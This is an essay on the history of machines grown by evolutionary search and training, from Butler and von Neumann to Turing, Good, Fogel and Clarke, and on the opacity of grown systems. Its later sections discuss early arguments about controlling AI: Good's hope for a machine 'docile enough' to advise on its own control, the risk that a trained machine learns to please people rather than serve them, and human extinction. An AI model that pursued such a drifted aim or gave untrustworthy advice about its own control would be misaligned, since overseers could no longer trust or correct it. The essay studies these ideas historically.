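# Thinking machines grown by evolutionary search: early predictions, experiments and safety questions

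## What it means to grow a machine instead of designing it

A grown machine gets its working structure from an automatic process, such as evolution, self-organisation or training, rather than from a designer's plan. In the 1950s and 1960s, several scientists and writers expected thinking machines to be grown, and a few tried it on the computers they had. Today's AI systems are also grown. Engineers choose the training data and procedure, but nobody writes out the steps the finished system follows to answer a question.

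Some early authors also saw that people who grow a machine might not understand it once it works. That worry may apply to every grown machine, including those grown by methods other than evolution, whether or not these authors were right about evolutionary search.

### How evolutionary search works

Evolutionary search makes varied copies of candidate solutions, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats. Its best-known form is the genetic algorithm. *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) describes it as a program that mimics biological evolution, either to solve a problem or to model an evolving system.

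A person first decides how to represent candidates, often as strings of zeros and ones, and the computer generates a starting population at random. A fitness function then scores each candidate. For a chess-playing program, the score could be the number of games it wins against the rest of the population. The computer picks parents, mostly from the high scorers, and makes new candidates by randomly changing a parent (mutation) or joining pieces of two parents (recombination). Another rule determines which old and new candidates stay, and the computer repeats the process from the scoring step.

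The computer must use chance to vary the candidates. Chance is optional in selection, as *Evolutionary Computing* points out, but with it, even a weak candidate may become a parent. TJHSST's *Sample Trace of the Genetic Algorithm* works through an example with four strings. Each string gets a slice of a roulette wheel proportional to its score, and a string with a slice of only 14 per cent is still picked once in the four spins.

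A smaller example can be worked out on paper. The goal is a string of eight ones, and a string's score is the number of ones in it. OPEAL's *The Canonical Genetic Algorithm*, a tutorial for programmers, lists counting ones among the most widely used test problems. In each round the two best strings become parents, so chance plays no part in selection. Swapping the parents' second halves gives two children, and a random flip changes one bit in each child. The parents and children together form the next generation.

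| Generation | String | Where it comes from | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A 01001000 | random | 2 |
| Start | B 11010010 | random | 4 |
| Start | C 00100101 | random | 3 |
| Start | D 10110110 | random | 5 |
| 1 | B 11010010 | kept | 4 |
| 1 | D 10110110 | kept | 5 |
| 1 | E 11110110 | first half of B, second half of D, third bit flipped | 6 |
| 1 | F 00110010 | first half of D, second half of B, first bit flipped | 3 |
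| 2 | D 10110110 | kept | 5 |
| 2 | E 11110110 | kept | 6 |
| 2 | G 11110111 | first half of E, second half of D, last bit flipped | 7 |
| 2 | H 10100110 | first half of D, second half of E, fourth bit flipped | 4 |

The best score rises from 5 to 6 to 7 and the average from 3.5 to 4.5 to 5.5, even though nobody specified which bits to change and two of the four mutations were harmful.

Selection can also discard useful bits, both in this example and in real searches. At the start, only A had a one in fifth place and only C had a one in eighth place, and the first round of selection removed both strings. By the second round, the parents, D and E, had identical second halves, so swapping those halves produced nothing new and all the progress came from mutation. A chance mutation restored the one in eighth place. The fifth place is still missing a one, and a copy of G has one chance in eight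 of getting it.

### Four ways to get a working machine

Ordinarily, a person writes the program and decides on the steps, their order and the form of the data. The program may still surprise its author, but somebody put each part there for a reason.

Someone who evolves a machine gives up control over its parts but still designs the notation for candidates, the fitness function, the rules of variation and selection, and the tests used to score candidates. The notation limits what the search can produce, so a search over eight-bit strings will never produce a nine-bit one. A quality that the fitness function leaves out has no direct effect on which candidates survive.

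A machine can also develop or organise itself. A person designs the elements, the local rules by which they act on one another, and the starting arrangement. The larger structure forms as the elements interact, and the process needs no score. Living things grow partly in this way. In a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann remarked that a gene probably does not contain a full description of the organism, only general cues. Development also combines easily with evolution, since a search can vary and score the growth rules and leave development to produce the larger structure.

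Training adjusts one machine over the course of its own experience. Today that machine is usually a neural network, a system of many simple connected units whose behaviour depends on the strengths of the connections. A person designs the layout of the units, the examples or rewards, the measure of error and the rule for changing the connections, and the training process sets their strengths.

Gradient descent, the rule behind today's networks, calculates how each connection strength affects the error, then changes every strength slightly to reduce it. Suppose a network with a single connection multiplies its input by a strength w, and the right answer for an input of 2 is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising w lowers the error. Subtracting 0.05 times the slope moves w to 1.8, and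 the squared error falls to 5.76. A second step takes w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.07. Repeated steps bring w close to 3, where the error is zero.

A large network has billions of connection strengths, and one round of calculation gives the slope for all of them. The main practical difference is that each trial in evolutionary search shows only how well the whole candidate did. But evolutionary search also works where no slope exists, for instance when a candidate is a list of instructions and the smallest possible change is to swap one instruction for another.

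Training by reward is closer to evolution than training on right answers is, because the system only gets a score for its actions. Alan Turing's 1950 "child machine", which a teacher would educate partly by reward and punishment, fits in this category. Richard Friedberg's 1958 programs, which a computer altered by trial and error, are harder to classify because they have features of both evolution and training.

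### Three kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when its makers cannot explain how it produces its behaviour, or cannot predict that behaviour, even with full access to its parts. Opacity covers three different problems, and a system can have any one of them without the others.

A system can be too large to read and still be easy to understand. A printed table of the products of all pairs of whole numbers below a million would have a trillion entries, and reading them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. Yet the table's plan is obvious, and anyone who can multiply can work out any entry.

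A system can also be small and match no human plan. For example, a fixed list of about twenty compare-and-swap steps is enough to put any eight numbers in order. An evolutionary search can look for such a list by scoring how many test inputs each candidate sorts. The result is easy to check because, by a known theorem, a list that sorts all 256 patterns of eight zeros and ones will sort any eight numbers. Once a list passes, everyone knows it will output the numbers in order. But its steps need not fall into stages that each have a purpose, and a reader may never find a better explanation of the list than the steps themselves.

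The remaining problem is behaviour that nobody can predict without running the system. Even a simple arithmetic rule can produce it, though a person designed every part of the rule. The rule takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until it reaches 1. Starting from 26 takes 10 steps and starting from 28 takes 18, but starting from 27 takes 111 and climbs as high as 9,232. Nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the number of steps, and nobody has proved that every starting number reaches 1.

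A large neural network may have all three problems, but we can infer little about the others from a finding about one. For example, better tools for reading a network would help with its size, but we might still find no organisation that a person can follow.

Von Neumann's lecture contains an early argument for why that could happen. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a finite network of idealised nerve cells can carry out any behaviour that can be described completely and unambiguously in a finite number of words. For simple behaviours, the description is easier to work with than the network. But von Neumann pointed out that a full description of recognising triangles would have to cover ones with curved sides, ones with gaps in their outlines and ones merely suggested by shading, and that triangles are a tiny part of seeing that one shape resembles another. He thought it possible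 that the wiring of the visual brain is itself the simplest description of what it does, and that any description in words would be longer and more complicated. He supported this conjecture with a general reference to results in logic. If it is right about some machine, even a complete wiring diagram would not lead to a short explanation of what the machine does, because none would exist.

McCulloch, who was in the audience, said he envied von Neumann for working on machines that came with a blueprint. Psychiatrists, he said, had to deal with "an alien, or enemy's, machine" and did not know exactly what it was supposed to do. An engineer who grows a machine is in a somewhat similar position, but can inspect every part, which no psychiatrist could, and usually knows how the machine was scored.

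### From Butler to von Neumann

The idea that machines might evolve is nearly as old as Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859). In 1860, the American botanist Asa Gray compared natural selection to the way people alter boats and keep the best ones, and considered what would follow "if boats could engender". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about self-reproducing machines, identifies this passage as perhaps the first published comparison of its kind.

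Samuel Butler, an Englishman then farming sheep in New Zealand, asked in his letter *Darwin Among the Machines* what sort of creature would succeed humans as the ruler of the earth, and answered that people were already making it. The Press of Christchurch printed the letter, signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863. Butler suggested that usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He wrote that the watch had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction.

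Butler's machines thus descended from earlier ones and were subject to selection, but human inventors still supplied the variations. He expected people to keep control of the machines' reproduction unless the machines developed reproductive organs of a kind hardly yet conceivable. He feared that people would come to depend on machines and called for every machine to be destroyed, adding that if this was already impossible, human servitude had begun. He did not worry that people would fail to understand the machines, which in his future have physicians "thoroughly acquainted with their constitutions". It is unclear how seriously to take the letter, since commentators still disagree about whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it.

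Alfred Marshall, later a founder of neoclassical economics, came closer to a mechanism. In "Ye Machine", a paper he read to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, he imagined a device with many wheels. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine would join them with a light band, and each repetition would tighten the band, until turning one wheel tended to turn the other. This is learning by association, and the bands work roughly like the connections in a neural network. Taylor and Dorin's *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* quotes at length a passage in which Marshall supposed that the machine could make others like itself. The descendants would differ slightly by accident, and those that best suited their surroundings would find fuel most easily and run longest. Inherited instinct would build up without anyone choosing which machines survived. This thought experiment did not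 appear in print until 1994, so it can hardly have guided the people who tried to evolve programs in the 1950s.

Von Neumann expressed the idea in logic. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter from the same history as *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he wanted immensely complex machines for hard scientific and engineering problems, and saw self-reproduction and evolution as a way to get them. The obstacle was an intuition that each generation ought to be simpler than the last, because a machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the other plus the equipment to carry it out. Yet living things clearly reproduce without becoming simpler each generation.

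His design has a builder that constructs whatever machine its instructions describe, a copier that duplicates instructions, and a controller. The controller has the builder make the new machine and the copier duplicate the instructions, then puts the copy inside the new machine and releases it. If the instructions describe the builder, copier and controller themselves, the whole assembly reproduces. The design depends on using the instructions in two ways, since the builder carries them out and the copier duplicates them without carrying them out.

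Because the machine both follows its instructions and copies them for its offspring, an accidental change in them can pass to all later generations. Von Neumann required such heritable mutations for true self-reproduction, since a growing crystal also copies itself. A change in the part that describes the builder, the copier or the controller usually leaves the offspring sterile. But the instructions may also describe an extra device that the machine makes as a by-product. If that part changes, the mutant still reproduces but makes a different device. Von Neumann concluded that machines below some minimum level of complication can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build their equals or better.

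Von Neumann had shown that heritable variation in machines is possible in principle, but he had not supplied a fitness function. He admitted that "efficiency" needed a clearer definition before anyone could say whether such machines would evolve towards more of it. He also couldn't test the design. The version he worked out in detail runs on a grid of cells, and one machine with its instructions needs about 200,000 of them, far more than a computer of the 1950s could simulate. A simplified version first ran in 1995, almost forty years after his death. According to *Self-Reproduction and Evolution in Cellular Automata* (2024), the first self-reproducing patterns on such a grid to show true Darwinian evolution were the "evoloops" of 1999. By then other researchers had been evolving much simpler things on computers for more than four decades.

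## What was predicted between 1948 and 1970

While von Neumann was working out how a machine could reproduce, Alan Turing was working on how a machine could come to think. In 1948 and again in 1950, Turing compared this problem with evolution. Over the next two decades a statistician, a group of engineers in San Diego, a psychiatrist writing with a technical journalist, and a novelist all described artificial minds that people would grow. Some meant evolution, while others expected a network to learn from experience or to develop as a child's brain does.

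Texts like these are good evidence of what their authors thought and when, but they cannot show that the ideas were sound or that many people agreed. The British statistician Irving John Good recalled in 1962, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, that most scientists had denied that intelligent machinery was feasible when Turing wrote about it.

### Turing on search, teaching and heredity

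Turing (1948) mentioned a "genetical or evolutionary search" in *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. He meant the search in nature for a combination of genes, with survival value as the criterion. He suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search, and he took the success of natural evolution as some support for that view. The passage does not give a date or estimate the resources needed, and it does not describe a genetic algorithm.

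In 1948 Turing wanted to build machines that would learn by training. He suggested that the cortex of a human infant is an "unorganised machine", largely random when first constructed but able to learn particular tasks. Webster's *Unorganized machines and the brain*, published by Compucology, explains the two artificial versions that Turing described. An A-type machine is a random network of simple logic gates, each of which takes two inputs and gives a 0 only when both are 1. A B-type machine adds a small modifying device to every connection, and a trainer changes the settings of these devices until the network does the desired task. In one of Webster's examples, changing a single training input switches a small network from computing "either or both" to "one but not both".

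A person would still have to design the gates, the modifiers and the training procedure, and a mistake there can make some tasks impossible. Webster found that a network with Turing's modifier on every connection cannot perform all logical operations, so training could not supply the missing ones. He remedied this by leaving some connections unmodified.

The other difficulty is finding good settings. If each modifier had only two settings, 20 modifiers would allow about a million patterns and 100 would allow about 10³⁰, so nobody could try them all. Webster recommends a genetic algorithm. To get a network that adds two binary digits, for instance, the computer would give each network in a population one point for each of the four possible sums it got right, then breed new networks from the high scorers.

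That would be a reasonable way to set up a B-type machine, but Webster also credits Turing with the idea because of the words "genetical search". William Langdon's bibliography of genetic programming also lists Turing's report under the keyword "genetic algorithms". The passage supports only the weaker claim that Turing saw natural evolution as a search and thought we could learn something about intelligence from the comparison. He did not propose evolving the settings of his machines. The report can't have done much to start the experiments of the 1950s, because it wasn't published until 1968.

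Turing made more use of heredity, mutation and selection in his 1950 article on whether machines can think. In his test, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a machine and a person and tried to tell which was which. He thought a machine with a store of about a billion binary digits could do well at this. But he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate about sixty programmers would need fifty years to fill the store, provided they threw nothing away. He wanted a quicker method, and suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then educating it.

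He did not expect the first child machine to be a good one. The experimenter would teach it, see how well it learned, and then try another. Turing compared the structure of the child machine to hereditary material, changes to that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. His proposal therefore places training inside a process like evolution, which improves the starting structure from one machine to the next.

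Turing hoped that this would be faster than natural evolution, because an experimenter need not wait for helpful random changes. Someone who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it. Choosing changes this way is close to ordinary engineering, where people build a version, test it and fix the faults. It works only if the experimenter can find the causes of the faults, and Turing remarked in the same article that a teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside the machine. Such a teacher would have to return to trial and error, which is slower.

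Turing left the designer to choose between making the child machine as simple as possible and building in a complete system of logical inference. The teacher would also need a language for giving instructions, because rewards and punishments carry little information. If each one settles a single yes-or-no question, twenty of them can pick out at most one behaviour from about a million. The same limit applies to an evolutionary search in which each candidate only passes or fails. Turing had tried rewards and punishments on one child machine and had taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success.

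He also recommended putting a random element into a learning machine. Many behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher, but a systematic search might first have to get through a large block of possibilities that contains none of them. He pointed out that evolution also searches at random and could hardly do otherwise, since nothing in nature keeps track of the gene combinations already tried.

Turing believed that in about fifty years, by the end of the century, a computer would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it after five minutes of questions. This forecast did not depend on how the machine was built, so a computer that passed would not show that he was right about child machines or mutations. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views and that the only really satisfactory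 support would come from waiting and doing the experiment.

### Good's lizard and his neural circuitry

Good had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the war and shared the idea of a machine that people would teach like a child, but he thought more about what such a machine would be made of. In an early statement about perceptrons, the trainable networks of the American psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, Good (1959) discussed the natural objection that nobody can hope to imitate intelligence without understanding accurately what it is. He answered that this does not strictly follow, because people might be able to copy the structure of the brain without understanding it.

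This reply shows only that the thing is possible in principle. A brain has many features, from its wiring to its chemistry, and someone who copies it without understanding it does not know which ones matter.

Good's 1962 essay appeared in *The Scientist Speculates*, an anthology of "partly-baked ideas" that he edited. He thought better programming might be enough to produce machine intelligence, but that machines might need some of the brain's biological structure. Such machines would contain networks that looked random and might be partly random. Good cited Friedberg's self-altering programs and Arthur Samuel's draughts player as existing uses of reinforcement, which strengthens whatever led to a success and weakens whatever led to a failure. He expected reinforcement to work much better on a network in which many parts operate at once. Trainers would begin as they would with a baby, using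 demonstration, reward and punishment, and would later talk to the machine as well. Good thought an ordinary computer joined to such a network "might well be the solution".

In the essay, Good used evolution as evidence about where the difficulty lies. He wrote that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only a million of them in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to make a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which can't play draughts. If people could do that, he thought, they could probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and a baby Newton would take only a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine, teach it about its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

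The lizard argument has some force against anyone who measures progress by playing draughts and proving theorems, since evolution took a very long time to produce animals that could do neither. But the time evolution spent on something is an uncertain guide to how hard it is to build. Before the first lizard, evolution also had to produce cells, digestion, bones and much else that a machine can do without. And some step that evolution took quickly in the last million years may still be hard for engineers to reproduce. Good gave no separate reason to think that getting from lizard to baby is mostly a matter of money.

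He guessed, "for what it is worth", that "all this will come to pass" in 1978. He also expected the cost to be very high, because the human cortex has some ten billion neurons with perhaps a hundred branches each, or about a trillion branches in all. But he added that he might have overestimated the cost, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron, so one component might do the work of many neurons.

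Good took seriously the possibility that he was wrong and that machines might be merely very useful for finding information, translating, and writing uninspired music and poetry. If machines had such a limit, he thought the main hope for an explosive advance in the sciences and arts would lie in specially bred human geniuses. He considered it "odds on" that there was no such limit. In a note, he passed on a warning from a colleague, R. A. Fairthorne, that experiments on artificial neural nets can be very misleading when the nets have too few components. If Fairthorne was right, the small networks that people could build in 1962 were a poor test of Good's forecast, whether they succeeded or failed.

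Good returned to the subject at much greater length in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He finished the first draft in April 1963, only a year or so after the essay. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He believed the first such machine was most likely to incorporate "vast artificial neural circuitry". It would learn from experience by positive and negative reinforcement, and its instructor would teach it much as one teaches a child. Good did not propose to breed it. He also did not expect people to keep growing machines through such training, because ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, on principles he declined to guess.

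Good suggested how the training might work physically. The machine would need a huge number of parts working at the same time, and they would be difficult to wire, so each part might instead contain a tiny radio transmitter and receiver with a range much shorter than the machine. Two nearby parts would be connected if they used the same or close frequencies, and more accurate tuning would make the connection stronger. A reward would improve the tuning. This is a neural network in today's sense, although Good had no equivalent of gradient descent.

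The paper is more explicit than the essay about what people would have to supply. Good thought that designing the machine required a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both. He contributed a "subassembly" theory, which modified the Canadian psychologist Donald Hebb's idea that neurons which repeatedly fire together become linked into groups that act as units. A designer might not need a detailed theory of meaning, because the network would "largely take care of it", but only if someone chose the network's parameters correctly and connected it properly to its inputs and outputs. Good offered no blueprint, and expected people to find the right parameters, and even the right design philosophy, through repeated rounds of speculation, theory and experiment.

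Good supposed that an artificial neuron might cost roughly ten dollars. A hundred billion dollars would then buy ten billion of them, perhaps enough to simulate every neuron of a brain. He thought people might conceivably raise £100 million, though he doubted that they would. He had seen an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes was worth £100 billion to the world, and he put the possible value of an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that figure. On these numbers, £100 million would be worth spending even for a one-in-a-billion chance of success. However, Good also said that the machine's value might be positive or negative, and if it were negative, the same calculation would be a reason not to build it.

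Good's figures for the cortex were also uncertain, and a price per neuron means little when the number of connections per neuron is so poorly known. In 1962 he had estimated that the cortex had ten billion neurons with about a hundred branches each. In the paper he gave it about five billion neurons, each with twenty to eighty branches and thousands of connections, and reported that a speaker at a recent meeting had put the number of connections per neuron at 300,000.

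Good replaced his earlier guess of 1978 with a longer period, and thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He expected people working closely with computers to achieve enough by about 1980 to attract large grants for further development.

### Fogel's case for simulating evolution

Lawrence Fogel was an electrical engineer at General Dynamics in San Diego who had worked in the 1950s on mathematical models of the pilot as one component of an aircraft's control system. According to *Dr. Lawrence J. Fogel*, a short biography from the American Society for Cybernetics, he began a research programme in 1961 to produce artificial intelligence by simulating evolution on computers, rather than by the more usual method of modelling human biology and psychology. His 1964 doctoral dissertation was titled *On the Origin of Intellect*.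 Two years later he published *Artificial Intelligence Through Simulated Evolution* with his colleagues Alvin Owens and Michael Walsh.

Fogel defined intelligent behaviour as the ability to predict one's environment combined with the ability to turn each prediction into a suitable response, given some goal. His reasoning started from this definition, which Warren Brodey, a psychiatrist, and Nilo Lindgren describe in *Human Enhancement*, a survey for engineers from about 1968. A computer can easily measure how good a prediction is, so the definition provides a score that can be used for selection.

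The "organism" in his scheme is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed number of internal states and responds to each input by giving an output and moving to a next state. The computer starts with an arbitrary organism and measures how well it predicts a series of symbols. In each generation, the computer compares one parent with one mutant and keeps the better predictor as the next parent. It stops when it reaches a set limit on cost.

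Suppose the environment is the series 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 1 1, and the organism must predict each symbol after the first. An organism that always predicts a repeat of the last symbol is right 3 times out of 8. A mutant that always predicts 1 is right 6 times and replaces its parent, although it is simpler and ignores its input. A later mutant might predict 0 after two 1s in a row and 1 otherwise, and it would be right every time. The programmer never tells the computer that the series repeats every three symbols, but still designs the score and the rules of mutation.

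Fogel hoped to build an intelligent machine without first finding out how the brain works, as anyone modelling the brain would have to do. Nobody in the 1960s knew how it worked. Evolution is much easier to describe, and it has already produced intelligence at least once. Simulating it requires no theory of memory or meaning, which Good still thought somebody would have to work on.

The weak point is that a simple process may take a very long time. Evolution in nature had billions of years and enormous populations, and we need some reason to expect that a computer can manage with less. Fogel's definition is also questionable, because it requires a person to provide the goal from outside, and it is not obvious that an organism that gets better at predicting symbols will come to do the other things we call intelligent.

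Fogel's ambitions went well beyond short series of symbols. He regarded the scientific method as an evolutionary process, in which people vary their models of the world and keep the ones that fit, and he thought a computer could simulate it. Brodey and Lindgren describe his attempts to develop a succession of models of how sensed variables are related. At a simple level, the computer would mutate models at random, and at higher levels it would combine selected models into new ones. They report that his experiments had so far dealt only with relatively simple problems. Neither their survey nor the biography gives a date by which Fogel expected an intelligent machine. Both accounts are admiring and second-hand, so they are better evidence of his aims than of how strong his case was.

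### The wider meaning of "evolutionary" in the late 1960s

Brodey and Lindgren wanted machines that would respond intelligently to the individual people using them, and they believed artificial intelligence would be the crucial ingredient. They wrote that it "may come about" through computer simulation of evolutionary processes. They did not expect it to come simply or all at once, and they gave no date, but they thought designers should feel some urgency because parts of it already existed. They also took seriously a 1966 remark by Marvin Minsky, a leading American AI researcher, that a rapid evolutionary process would begin once programs had a genuine capacity for self-improvement.

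Brodey and Lindgren use the word "evolutionary" broadly in their article. Besides Fogel's programs, they discuss a self-organising controller for aircraft that injects random noise into its own signals, compares the aircraft's performance before and after, and quickly settles on the signals that help. This is trial and error by one machine without offspring, so it is closer to training than to evolution. Minsky's remark is about programs that improve themselves, which need not involve random variation or a population. Brodey and Lindgren also call the exchange between designers and their machines evolutionary, a sense that would include almost any long engineering project.

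Counting every use of the word "evolution" would greatly overstate the support for evolved machines in the 1960s. Of the work Brodey and Lindgren describe at any length, only Fogel's is an evolutionary search.

They did notice that, because mutation is random, the outcome is not wholly predictable, and they wrote that the evolved logic "may well be a surprise to the programmer". They made a similar observation about a system that was designed rather than evolved. William Kilmer, working from Warren McCulloch's studies of the brain stem, had designed a computer model in which a dozen modules exchange guesses, usually for fewer than 15 rounds, until they agree on one of four modes of behaviour. Kilmer told them that the system was so complex that its designers had to play with it to find the best way to use it, and even to describe it, although they had chosen every part of it.

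The English cyberneticist Gordon Pask argued that machines meant to work with people on new problems would need evolutionary processes inside them. When the goals and concepts produced by these processes first arose, they could not be completely described in the language the system was then using. A description would become possible only as selection went on. On his view, a failure to explain a concept at first would not show that it had no explanation.

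### Clarke's artificial brains

The best-known version of the idea is in the novel *2001* (Clarke, 1968), which explains the origin of HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship. In the novel, Minsky and Good showed in the 1980s how neural networks could be generated automatically to suit any learning program. People could then grow artificial brains by a process very like the development of a human brain. Clarke wrote that nobody would ever know the precise details of any particular artificial brain, and that the details would in any case be far too complex for people to understand.

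Minsky and Good were real researchers, and the Chessprogramming wiki lists both as advisers on Stanley Kubrick's film *2001*. According to the SF Encyclopedia's *2001* entry, Clarke wrote the novel alongside the screenplay and finished it two years before the film's 1968 release, but Kubrick delayed publication. The text therefore dates from about 1966, soon after Good's paper came out. Clarke had good access to informed opinion, but that also means his book is not independent support for Good's views. As a novelist, he also didn't need to estimate how likely the event was, and a date in the 1980s suited a story set in 2001. The passage shows that by the mid-1960s Clarke found it plausible that people would grow a mind and never know how it worked.

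| Author | Year | Process | Date given | Remark on opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1948 | Training of random networks; evolution mentioned as a search in nature | None in the passage on search | None in the passage on search |
| Turing | 1950 | Training of a child machine, with changes to its structure from one machine to the next | About 2000, for the conversation test | The teacher is often largely ignorant of what goes on inside |
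| Good | 1962 | Training of partly random networks | 1978, as a guess | A machine's "judgement" is a decision whose logic its designers do not fully understand |
| Good | 1965 | Training of vast neural circuitry | Probably before 2001 | A theory of the brain will partly explain the machine's behaviour |
| Fogel, Owens and Walsh | 1966 | Evolution of finite-state machines | None in the two accounts | None in the biography |
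| Brodey and Lindgren | About 1968 | Simulated evolution, among other methods | None | The evolved logic may surprise the programmer |
| Clarke | 1968 | Development of neural networks, guided by a learning program | 1980s, in fiction | Nobody will know the details or be able to understand them |

Clarke compares the way his brains are grown to the growth of a single human brain, which happens again in every child. In his account, the learning program determines what the network will do. His networks can replicate themselves, but replication alone is not evolution, as von Neumann's example of the crystal makes clear. Clarke describes no population of competing brains and no selection among slightly different copies, so his passage is not a prediction about evolution.

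Good's predicted date of 1978 was for trained networks, so it doesn't show how soon he expected anyone to evolve an intelligent program. If evolutionary search could never produce intelligence, that would undermine Fogel's main idea but not Good's, because Fogel had based his programme on evolution as an alternative to modelling people.

Clarke also went further than Good on opacity. Good allowed for decisions that the designers did not fully understand, but he expected the subassembly theory to explain part of what an ultraintelligent machine did. He also imagined teaching a trained machine about its own construction so that it could design a better one. Nobody in Clarke's novel knows the machine's construction well enough to teach it.

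## The first arguments about understanding and control

In his novel, Clarke asserts without argument that nobody will understand an artificial brain that people have grown. Turing had given reasons for expecting something similar in 1950, and Good had suggested that a designer's ignorance is part of what we mean when we credit a machine with judgement. Neither man presented this ignorance as a danger in itself. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener did so in 1960, and Arthur Samuel, who had written a famous draughts program, replied four months later.

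### Turing's ignorant teacher

Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though the teacher might still be able to predict the machine's behaviour to some extent. He expected this ignorance to be greatest late in the education of a machine that had started from a well-tried design. A designer could therefore understand the starting program thoroughly and still lose track of how teaching changed it.

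A learning machine might have seemed paradoxical to some readers, because a machine's rules of operation are supposed to cover everything it will ever do. Turing replied that those rules stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules that hold temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. The comparison also helps explain the teacher's ignorance, since someone can know the Constitution by heart without knowing this year's laws.

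Turing disputed Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what we tell it to do. He said that people programming an ordinary calculation want a clear mental picture of the machine's state at every moment, and that they struggle to get one. He added that most programs we could put into a machine would make it do something that we could not make sense of or that looked random to us. He thought intelligent behaviour was probably a slight departure from the complete discipline of a calculation. It would include mistakes, because a learned process that was certain to give the right result could never be unlearned.

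Turing's claim that the teacher will often be ignorant of how the machine works rests on what it is like to teach children and to write programs. He admitted that his one experiment with a child machine had not really succeeded. The teacher could print out the machine's whole store, although Turing's billion digits would take decades to read, and Turing did not argue that someone who finished reading would be unable to explain the machine. His case is enough to support the modest claim that teachers will often be ignorant, because people teach children without knowing how a child's brain works, but not Clarke's claim that nobody could ever understand the machine.

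The remark about prediction is also limited, because a teacher who has watched a pupil for a long time can guess what it will do in familiar situations but has much less to go on in new ones. Knowing how the pupil worked might make up for the lack of experience.

### Good on judgement, aims and docility

In January 1958, Good gave a lecture on whether a machine could make probability judgements, which he published in 1959. He said there, and repeated in a note to his 1962 essay, that we would tend to call a machine's decision a judgement when its designers and programmers did not fully understand the logic behind it. He expected reinforcement to produce such judgements.

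If a draughts program gives up a piece because its programmer wrote a rule for that position, we would probably say it followed the rule. We are more inclined to say it used judgement if it is a trained program, it goes on to win, and nobody can explain the choice.

Another of his lectures explains why he expected designers to be in this position. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) proposed dividing the work between an ordinary computer and a partly random network. The computer would do the kinds of thinking that people had analysed completely, and designers would use the network for the rest because they did not fully understand it. He thought this split would roughly match the one between the conscious and the unconscious mind. People can recognise a face that they cannot draw, for example, and one of the best breast-stroke swimmers at his old school, an exceptionally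 intelligent person, could not describe how he swam.

Good's suggestion is plausible as a remark about how people talk, but it works less well as an account of what judgement is. People don't call a worn-out machine's wrong answer a judgement, even if nobody understands why the machine gave it, so a judgement presumably has to be a good decision as well. The suggestion also makes judgement depend on what the observer understands. If a designer works out the logic a year later, the decision stops being a judgement even though the machine hasn't changed. We don't treat people this way, since a doctor who can explain a diagnosis has still used judgement. The fact that nobody understands a machine's decisions is therefore poor evidence that it is intelligent.

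Good expected an "explosion" once somebody had built a machine that could design a better one. He thought this could lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem, and concluded that the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

He did not explain how to give a machine an aim. In the same lecture, he defined learning for an organisation that already has an aim and a procedure for achieving it. Such an organisation learns if it uses experience to change its procedure in a way that tends to improve it. But a trainer who uses reinforcement supplies only rewards and punishments, which may fit several aims equally well. For example, if people reward a machine whenever they are pleased, the rewards alone may not determine whether it learns to serve them or merely to please them. Its designers could try to find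 out by following the logic of its decisions, but Good expected there to be machines whose logic their designers could not fully follow.

By 1965 Good had added a condition. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The method of control would therefore come from the machine itself. A docile machine might give honest advice, but people would most need advice if the machine were not docile, and then they could not trust what it told them. If they don't understand the machine, they may be unable to tell whether it is docile. The condition could still be useful if people can check the advice without trusting the machine, as a mathematician can check somebody else's proof.

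Good still wanted the machine built. His 1965 paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building one early, although he also mentioned that the human race might become redundant. In the 1962 essay, he wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. Those in charge would still need a way to make the machine do what they wanted.

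Good feared that the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many exceedingly good ones would be very short. His most practical suggestion was to work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers, which he thought would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

### Wiener on speed and purpose

Norbert Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He also worried about time, but on the scale of the minutes or months a machine takes to do its job. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He thought this belief made people too confident that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing.

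He conceded that, in principle, we may eventually be able to understand the behaviour of any machine we can build. But understanding it might take years or even generations, and by then the machine would have finished its work. This could happen even if the machine were no more intelligent than we are, as long as it was faster at its task, just as a car can hit a wall before the driver has time to react.

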